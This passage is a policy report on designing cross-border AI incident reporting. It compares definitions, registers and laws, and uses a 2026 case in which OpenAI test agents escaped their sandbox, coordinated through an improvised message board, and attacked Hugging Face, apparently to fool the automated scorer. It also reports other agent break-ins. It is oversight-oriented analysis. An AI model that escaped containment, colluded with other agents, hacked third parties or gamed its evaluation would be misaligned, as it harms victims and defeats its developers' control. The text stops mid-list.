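# Standardised AI incident reporting across countries: how to design it, what cybersecurity teaches, and how the data can guide policy

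## What AI incident reporting is, and the incident that tested it

AI incident reporting means recording cases in which an AI system caused harm, or could have, and passing the record to people who can act on it. They may be regulators, the supplier of a faulty component, other companies that run similar systems, or the public. A report typically covers what the system did, whom it affected and what its operator did afterwards. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have had incident reporting for decades. In AI it is recent and patchy, and a company that works in several countries can face a different definition of "incident" in each.

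The usual case for reporting is that AI developers know far more than governments about what their systems do and where they fail, and have reasons to keep bad news to themselves. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that a duty to report serious events narrows this gap, and that real failures can help settle disagreements about risk in a field where experts have yet to agree on good practice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, makes the international case. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, want each country to learn from harms that occurred elsewhere before it repeats them. They also urge governments to agree on a format now, because aligning national schemes later would be slow and expensive.

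### Registers, standards, duties and disclosures

"Incident reporting" can refer to four different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A *register* is a maintained collection of incident records. The AI Incident Database, a public register run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors decide what to include. A typical entry, *Incident 1604*, contains a short description, an editor's dated notes, the names of the organisations that allegedly built, deployed or were harmed by the system, and links to twelve news articles and company statements.

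A *reporting standard* is an agreed set of definitions, fields and formats, and does not itself contain any incidents. The OECD's common framework, for example, lists what to record about any event. A ministry in one country and a volunteer database in another could both adopt it and then compare their records. Adopting the framework does not require companies to report anything.

That obligation comes from a *legal duty to report*, in which a statute names the companies that must report, the events covered and the authority that receives the reports. The reports may stay confidential, so a country can have a strict duty and no public register.

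*Vulnerability disclosure* is older than the other three and comes from software security. Someone who finds a weakness in a product tells its maker, ideally before anyone has exploited it, so the maker can fix it. The disclosure covers a flaw in a product, whereas an incident report covers an event. One episode can call for both, and a company can disclose a vulnerability without telling anyone what its AI system did.

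### Hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster

Perset and colleagues give the OECD's two basic definitions. An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. The OECD's 2024 paper on definitions adds two more severe categories. A *serious AI incident* involves death or comparably grave harm, and an *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

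A self-driving car can illustrate all four. If engineers discover that the software misreads stop signs in low sun, and nobody has crashed, they have found a hazard. If a car misreads a sign, drives through it and a passenger breaks a wrist, that is an incident. If the car kills a pedestrian, that is a serious incident. If a faulty update stops every car of that make across a large city, and ambulances cannot get through for days, that may be a disaster.

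A hazard becomes an incident when harm follows, which often depends on luck. A *near miss*, an event that almost became an incident, therefore counts as a hazard even when the failure behind it was serious. Bodies also use different terms for the more severe categories. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes "serious incident" a separate legal category.

### From volunteer databases to law

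The first AI incident registers came from outside government. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began as a private project in 2019, and the AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Both relied mainly on press coverage.

The OECD set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023 to write definitions and a reporting framework and to track real events. The first phase of its incident monitor began the same year. In its overview page, *AI Incidents*, the OECD says it started with international media reports because companies leave many incidents undisclosed, and it calls the monitor a "reality check" on the definitions. It adds that published cases are probably a small subset of the total. The common reporting framework followed in March 2025.

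Legislators took up the idea in the same period. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes Article 73 of the AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically. Congress had passed nothing comparable by September 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), federal law did not specify what an incident is, how to report one, who investigates it or for how long.

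### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The rules were roughly in that state when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lost control of a test. The test used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several OpenAI models could break into software. Each task went to an AI agent, a model that works through a problem step by step with software tools. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, had no part in the test.

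The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent left a note asking others for a missing file on an internal server from which many agents downloaded software. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access. OpenAI adds in its longer technical report that a security alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run, and that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity caused a server outage. The next day, responders took the server offline after finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. On 6 July OpenAI made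 a prompt vulnerability disclosure to JFrog, the developer of the server software, about the flaw the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July.

A new round of ExploitGym began on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents. Some of them rebuilt the message board and got back onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face without any human instruction to do so. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached limited internal data.

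The best figures for the number of agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. For the investigation, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined agent transcripts at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave no count in its own report but accepted the investigation's count as accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

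News of the event spread in stages:

- **16 July.** Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, made it public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and mentioned a report to law enforcement. The company did not yet know which model lay behind it.
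- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the breach had touched OpenAI's data.
- **19 July.** An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own research systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs, still without any sign of a link to Hugging Face.
- **20 July.** OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, contacted the company again, and concluded that the two investigations probably concerned the same event.
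- **21 July.** In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had driven the attack.
- **23 July.** A White House official told the news agency that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had received a briefing, as Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) records.
- **28 July.** OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services during the attack. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem at about the same time.
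- **5 August.** OpenAI staff described the message board at Black Hat, a security conference.
- **26 August.** OpenAI released its technical report, and the METR and Redwood investigators released theirs.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI recognised that its own agent was responsible for the hack. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report in which two people said that OpenAI realised this after reading Hugging Face's post of 16 July. OpenAI gives the date as 20 July, and it told Reuters, without giving details, that the story contained inaccuracies. OpenAI's account is more specific, since it identifies the evidence that linked its agent to the hack. But it is also a company's account of its own conduct, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed to leave OpenAI's handling of the incident out of their study.

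### The design questions

Whether the event counted as an incident depends on the definition. It fits the OECD's, and the machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), gives harm to property as the reason. In California, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Events in the weeks before the intrusion are harder to classify. The unauthorised internet access in May caused no known damage, so it looks like a hazard. The outage of 4 July hurt only OpenAI's own service, and the OECD definition leaves open whether damage to a developer's own property counts as harm.

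No single message would have served everyone who needed to know about the incident. Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents held, JFrog needed the details of its flaw, and the holders of the four other accounts needed a warning. Police and regulators had their own interests. OpenAI did notify several of these parties, but in the United States it arguably had no duty under the AI reporting laws to send a report to anyone. State officials asked for information afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general in late August. In Europe, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, according to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The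 source is weak, but it is reason enough not to assume that the Commission learned of the affair from the press. OpenAI has filed a formal EU incident report about a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

How soon a report should arrive depends on which event starts the clock. OpenAI went public only one day after it linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. But that was nine or ten days after the intrusion began, more than three weeks after responders first traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and about eight weeks after a team inside the company saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet.

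Neither company had enough evidence to explain the event alone. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 attacker actions but did not know whose model had produced them, and OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. They made the connection when they compared credentials and Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Early accounts also needed correction. OpenAI's statement of 21 July described models fixated on obtaining the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face also had to amend its post-mortem to make clear that Modal, a cloud company whose customer's application the agents had used, had not itself been breached. In this case, requiring a full explanation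 immediately would have produced a wrong one, while waiting for certainty would have delayed any report for weeks.

Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know in July, including how secure the sandbox was, what prompts the agents had received, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI voluntarily answered several of these questions in August. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the prompt.

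Knowledge of the incident spread poorly, even inside OpenAI. The company acknowledges that the leaders who handled the response to the 4 July outage did not realise that the message board existed or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in use in May. Public registers could record only what the two firms and journalists had released, and the OECD's monitor split the event across at least three entries. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their own models within weeks of OpenAI's announcement. We cannot tell from the public record whether a notice from OpenAI in late June would have prompted them to look sooner.

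## Deciding who reports, who receives and what the system is for

In another OpenAI incident in 2026, one of the company's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised for completing its internal investigation before sharing anything. The purpose of a report determines whom a company should tell and how much it should know first.

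### Purpose comes first

Incident reports can serve at least four purposes, and each calls for a different arrangement.

A reporting system for learning should find out what failed so that others can avoid it. The best-informed reporters are often the engineers who watched the failure, and they will speak more freely to a body that cannot fine their employer. That body can publish the lesson and withhold the names. A system for enforcement needs the legally responsible company to report names and dates to a regulator that can act on them. In an emergency, whoever notices the problem first should report it to whoever can stop the damage. A brief warning that day is more useful than a full account a week later, and it may have to stay secret until someone has fixed the flaw. A system for public accountability has to be open, and it needs reports from victims, journalists and other outsiders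 because the company may prefer to stay silent.

Learning and enforcement are the hardest goals to combine. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They found that few systems pursue both goals, because the goals tend to require opposite designs. Few people will use a voluntary scheme that sends candid reports straight to an agency that issues fines. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems. They set emergency response aside as a different design problem.

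Proposals for AI incident reporting often leave out these decisions. Wei and Heim coded 30 articles that discussed it. Thirteen omitted who would submit reports, who would receive them, or both, and 14 omitted what the recipient would do next.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions. The last column below adds California's frontier AI law, SB 53, classified on the same dimensions using the law's text on the legal site CounselStack.

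| Dimension | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Some of each: evidence for policymakers, and a legal duty on developers |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Frontier developers and the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Safety, and some security |
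| How far the risk has developed | Hazard; hazardous situation; near miss; harm event | Mainly harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Mandatory for frontier developers, voluntary for the public |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing with trusted bodies; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Review, optional sharing with other authorities, an anonymised annual summary |

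The OECD uses "hazard" to mean an event, but Wei and Heim use it to mean a dangerous condition or capability inside a system. They use "situation" for a hazard exposed to an environment where it could do harm.

The nine industries were nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim looked for common practices among them, so most of their findings describe how established systems work rather than prove that a given design makes an industry safer.

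The recipient's powers make a large difference. A regulator usually receives the reports where companies have a duty to report, while voluntary schemes more often use an agency with no power to punish. The best-known voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US aviation regulator handed to NASA because NASA does not regulate airlines. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the US rail regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. A neutral recipient is evidently not enough if companies see no benefit in joining. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and employ almost no unionised staff (unions helped run another of the aviation regulator's voluntary programmes).

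Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. Deterrence may explain the reduction. Mandatory reporting also produces many reports. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database.

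No single group sees every incident either. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% filed by others. The regulator runs eight voluntary programmes for pilots, dispatchers, technicians and other groups.

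### The case for a hybrid

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, draws a similar conclusion in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. It proposes three channels side by side:

- mandatory reporting, in which organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency;
- voluntary reporting, in which individuals and groups may report other incidents to an agency or professional body under clear guidelines;
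- citizen reporting, in which the public, journalists and watchdog organisations can document what they find.

CSET argues that each reporting channel fails on its own. Healthcare relied on voluntary reporting, which left incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government moved from voluntary standards towards mandates in selected areas. For AI, CSET found only citizen reporting in use, in just two organisations. CSET wrote before the US state laws existed, so that finding is out of date, but its argument about channels does not depend on it.

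California has parts of the hybrid, since developers must report incidents and members of the public may report them through the same portal. However, on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page that hosts the portal, Cal OES invites reports only about "critical safety incidents", so a company has no obvious place to report an instructive near miss.

CSET also calls its framework "federated", meaning that one government body sets minimum requirements and other agencies or non-governmental organisations adapt them. The term could mislead, because the rules are set centrally and only the operation is spread out. This can work inside one country, but no body has the power to set minimum requirements across countries, so governments would have to agree on them.

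### Three ways to arrange the registers

**One central body** could take all reports and route each to the right agency, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does for pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. A company would need to know only one address, which would have helped in the Medicare case. But the system would then depend on that body's staff, security and independence. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that could make them look bad. A single store of unpatched weaknesses would also attract spies and criminals. A global body would need governments to let an outside institution hold their companies' secrets, and the United States and China seem unlikely to agree to that soon.

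**National authorities could collect reports and share them.** Pesticide reporting in the US works roughly this way, across five levels. Local and state systems handle ordinary cases and pass upwards those that others could learn from. One weakness is duplication. Wei and Heim count 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 cyber reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. Another weakness is that many laws make sharing optional. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", after weighing trade secrets and security. The list names no foreign government, so a report filed in California has no set route to EU authorities. Within the US, Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports over a platform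 that financial regulators already use.

Volunteers and universities can start independent registers joined by a common standard without waiting for a treaty, and no single government can shut them all down. But nobody has to report to them. Wei and Heim found that existing AI databases often lack the detail needed for learning, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. A common format would make such records comparable but not more complete. Stanford University's register of dam incidents does better because federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations contribute to it. Eight of the nine industries have other reporting systems besides independent databases.

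National authorities with a shared minimum standard seem the most workable option for AI incidents that cross borders, because they already have powers over companies and a new world body would not. Independent registers would still be useful as a check on what governments choose to record.

### Who could run a global register

Of the four international bodies discussed, two are candidates and two serve mainly as models. None can order an AI developer to report incidents.

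The OECD has done the most preparation. It has published definitions and a reporting framework, and it runs a working monitor. But its recommendations are not binding, and China is not a member. The United Nations has the widest membership, and in 2023 its AI advisory group called for a global incident reporting system. Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that no international institution had implemented such a system.

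The International Atomic Energy Agency runs three incident systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Governments submit the reports, and a country generally needs a national reporting system before it can join. The International Civil Aviation Organization shares accident information under an annex to the treaty that governs civil aviation. Both organisations rely on member states that already have domestic reporting duties, though neither has a mandate over AI. A global AI register built the same way would need those duties in place first. The OECD could start with its members, but that would leave out China, one of the two leading AI powers.

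### Who receives reports now

| Recipient | Who reports to it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product safety | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Duty set out in Article 73 of the AI Act; start date unclear |
| EU AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Operating, with enforcement powers |
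| California's Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Portal open |
| New York's DIGIT office | Frontier developers | Registration open; duty starts 1 January 2027 |
| US federal channel under the Super Intelligence Force | AI developers | Under design |
| Three US federal agencies: NIST, the NSA and CISA | Developers that train and test advanced agents, voluntarily | Guidance published in October |
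| Chinese government | Providers of generative AI services | Duty in a regulation of August 2023 |

China's reporting duty has a different purpose from the rest. According to Wei and Heim, companies must report "illegal content" to the government and give users a way to report problems.

The EU's AI Office is the only recipient that has visibly acted on a major agent incident. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August and it sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of a Euronews report, adds that the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Fischer and Presta go further, saying that the office opened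 an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Both they and GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) confirm that OpenAI had notified EU authorities.

California's office has the longest-running duty in the US, but outsiders will see little of what it receives. The law exempts the reports from public records requests. Even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may have passages removed as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals. SB 53 allows the office to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict. A developer could then choose to follow the federal rule instead, which might not require any report to California. A developer that made this choice would break California law if it failed to follow the federal rule, so even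 voluntary federal guidance could become binding.

New York separates receiving reports from enforcing the law, at least on paper. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator, will oversee incident reporting. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the attorney general's separate enforcement unit, announced on 17 November. DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. It opened its portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which adds that reports to DIGIT are also exempt from public records law.

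The federal reporting channel is the least settled. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force told companies it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Emergent, a software vendor, reported in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* that Michael was still working on reporting protocols with companies in mid-November. The page is a weak source because its dates are inconsistent.

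A day after that first meeting, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Companies can share such incidents, and near misses, with the three agencies.

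Washington may therefore end up with two reporting channels, and their purposes are already mixed. The task force's leaders include the director of national intelligence and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies. The aviation experience suggests that this is a poor setting for candid reports about near misses. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so its position is closer to NASA's in aviation.

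### Reporting beyond frontier developers

Most duties aimed at severe AI failures fall on the companies that build the largest models. New York's law, for instance, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Bot Mutiny). Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that these duties leave out a growing share of the risk.

Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain of deployment, including businesses that build services on other companies' models. They argue that anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot observe what happens there and so cannot report it. They also argue that the threshold relies on computing power, which measures how much effort went into training, whereas the danger from an agent depends more on its autonomy, its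 tools and where it is used.

They point to a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, and to Meta's agent system, Muse, which reached more than four million users soon after its September release. These examples are evidence of what could happen more than of unreported incidents. The best-known agent break-ins of 2026 involved frontier developers' own models. But a break-in by an independently run agent might never be identified as an AI incident, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have happened.

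Outside evaluators and victims can report incidents as well as developers, even when frontier models are involved. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and Fischer and Presta say that Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked. A reporting channel for evaluators would have given the laboratory its own way to report the incident. Victims can report, as Hugging Face did in July, even when no developer is watching the agent.

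The main objection to wider duties is that they could overwhelm the recipient. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can flood a system with reports of little use, and that ordinary product complaints can crowd out safety problems. This is a practical concern for an office as small as New York's. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists how to triage incident information among the design choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

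The objection applies more strongly to requiring everyone to report than to allowing it. SB 53 already distinguishes the two, since the state must review reports from frontier developers and may review those from the public. Businesses that offer AI services could do some of the filtering. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. Requiring service providers to pass on only the most serious complaints would capture many incidents involving open models. It would still miss incidents involving agents that individuals run for themselves, which victims will usually have to report first.

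## Deciding which events must be reported

A company with a duty to report must decide whether a given event triggers that duty. The definitions in use in late 2026 differ mainly on whether the event must already have harmed someone. Under the rules in the EU and the three US states with frontier AI laws, it usually must. US federal guidance also covers events that have not caused harm, but following it is voluntary.

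### The definitions

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set them out:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
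- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Both of the Act's reporting duties rely on this definition. Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, is the relevant one for a company like OpenAI. The report must also cover "possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

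The definition leaves several terms vague or undefined, which DLA Piper (2025) notes has drawn broad industry criticism. Draft guidance from the European Commission narrows one of them by counting a breach of fundamental rights only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale, as when recruitment software discriminates against a group of applicants (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*). But the guidance covers only high-risk systems, so it does not clarify what "serious" means for a general-purpose model.

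California's law has four limbs. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), any of these is a *critical safety incident*:

1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
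4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Of the reporting criteria, only the one on deception can apply when nobody has been harmed.

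New York and Illinois use California's definition, but New York first passed a broader one. In the original RAISE Act, which CounselStack reproduces, a "safety incident" included a frontier model acting without a user's request and the critical failure of any technical or administrative control. The event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm did not have to occur. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then agreed to amendments that aligned the law with California's.

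Illinois's governor signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026, days before the Hugging Face break-in. The duty to report arises once a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, as Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's incident reporting duty starts then, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

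The federal definitions come from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). An *SI control incident* occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Unauthorised payments or movements of physical machinery would count even if no hacking was involved. A *control near-miss* is an event that stopped short of a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

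"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If a criminal hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, the result may be a cybersecurity incident, but the agencies do not treat it as primarily a control incident. "Significant" is less clear, and the agencies list a severity score as future work.

### The Hugging Face incident under each definition

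The table applies these definitions to two events in the OpenAI affair: the unauthorised internet access that a team at OpenAI noticed in May, and the break-in of 11 to 13 July. Some of the rules did not yet apply, so the table shows whether their wording covers these events, not whether OpenAI broke the law.

| Trigger | Status in early December 2026 | Internet access in May | Break-in in July |
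|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident, Article 55 | In force | No; no known harm | Arguable; depends mainly on what counts as serious harm to property |
| EU serious incident, Article 73 | Start date unclear | No | Probably not; a hacking test is unlikely to be a high-risk system |
| California, the three limbs that require harm | In force | No | No; no known injuries or damage near $1 billion |
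| California, deception limb | In force | Arguable | Arguable, but state officials said the hack fell below the threshold |
| New York and Illinois | Start on 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| New York's original "safety incident" | Never took effect | Probably | Probably |
| US control incident | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |

Agents began leaving notes for one another on 12 May, before any of them is known to have reached the internet. These notes look more like a control near-miss.

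California's officials could say that the hack fell below their threshold because of how SB 53 is worded. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control. The agents' behaviour fits the catastrophic-risk provision almost exactly, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far too small to qualify.

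The deception limb comes closer to applying, because the agents' apparent aim of fooling the automated scorer was arguably an attempt to deceive the developer. The exception for tests might not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But a scorer may not count as "controls or monitoring", and it is debatable whether the episode demonstrated a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. Applying the limb also requires judging what a model was trying to do, and in this case outside investigators published their judgement more than six weeks after the attack.

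Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had wanted a broader law. The governor vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, and signed the narrower SB 53 instead. Wiener now calls that choice a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. The first claim is plausible but not certain. The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers and private code could amount to serious harm to property. If the agents reached personal information, a breach of data protection law might also count as a rights violation. But nobody has published an estimate of the damage, and it is unclear how much damage counts as serious.

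OpenAI's own practice does not settle which events must be reported. It notified the EU about Hugging Face and the German wiki, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that it filed no formal report about a third event, the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a training company's blog post, suggests that OpenAI has reported more than the law required. Fischer and Presta observe that, for now, companies largely decide for themselves what to report.

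Bastians and Herbosch's second claim is easier to accept, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its outcome. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Gemini model that entered three companies' systems had guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of its test. If an intrusion like that does no damage, it may not cause any of the four outcomes in the EU definition. The deception part of California's definition would not cover an honest mistake either, but the federal definition could, because it does not depend on the model's intent.

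The incident may also be exempt from the AI Act because it happened during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they reach the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had intended ExploitGym to run in isolation, and the Act has no rule on whether an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

### A stress test with ten incidents

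Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, say that nobody had previously checked whether AI reporting criteria catch the events they are meant to catch when applied to real incidents. They wrote eight criteria of their own, drawing on AI law and on rules for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, finance and cybersecurity. The criteria decide whether an incident needs an international response, which is a higher bar than a report to a national regulator. An assessor works through these questions in order:

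1. Was AI a cause, and how confident can we be?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, apply?
3. Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these triggers escalation immediately, whether or not harm has followed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
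5. What type of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
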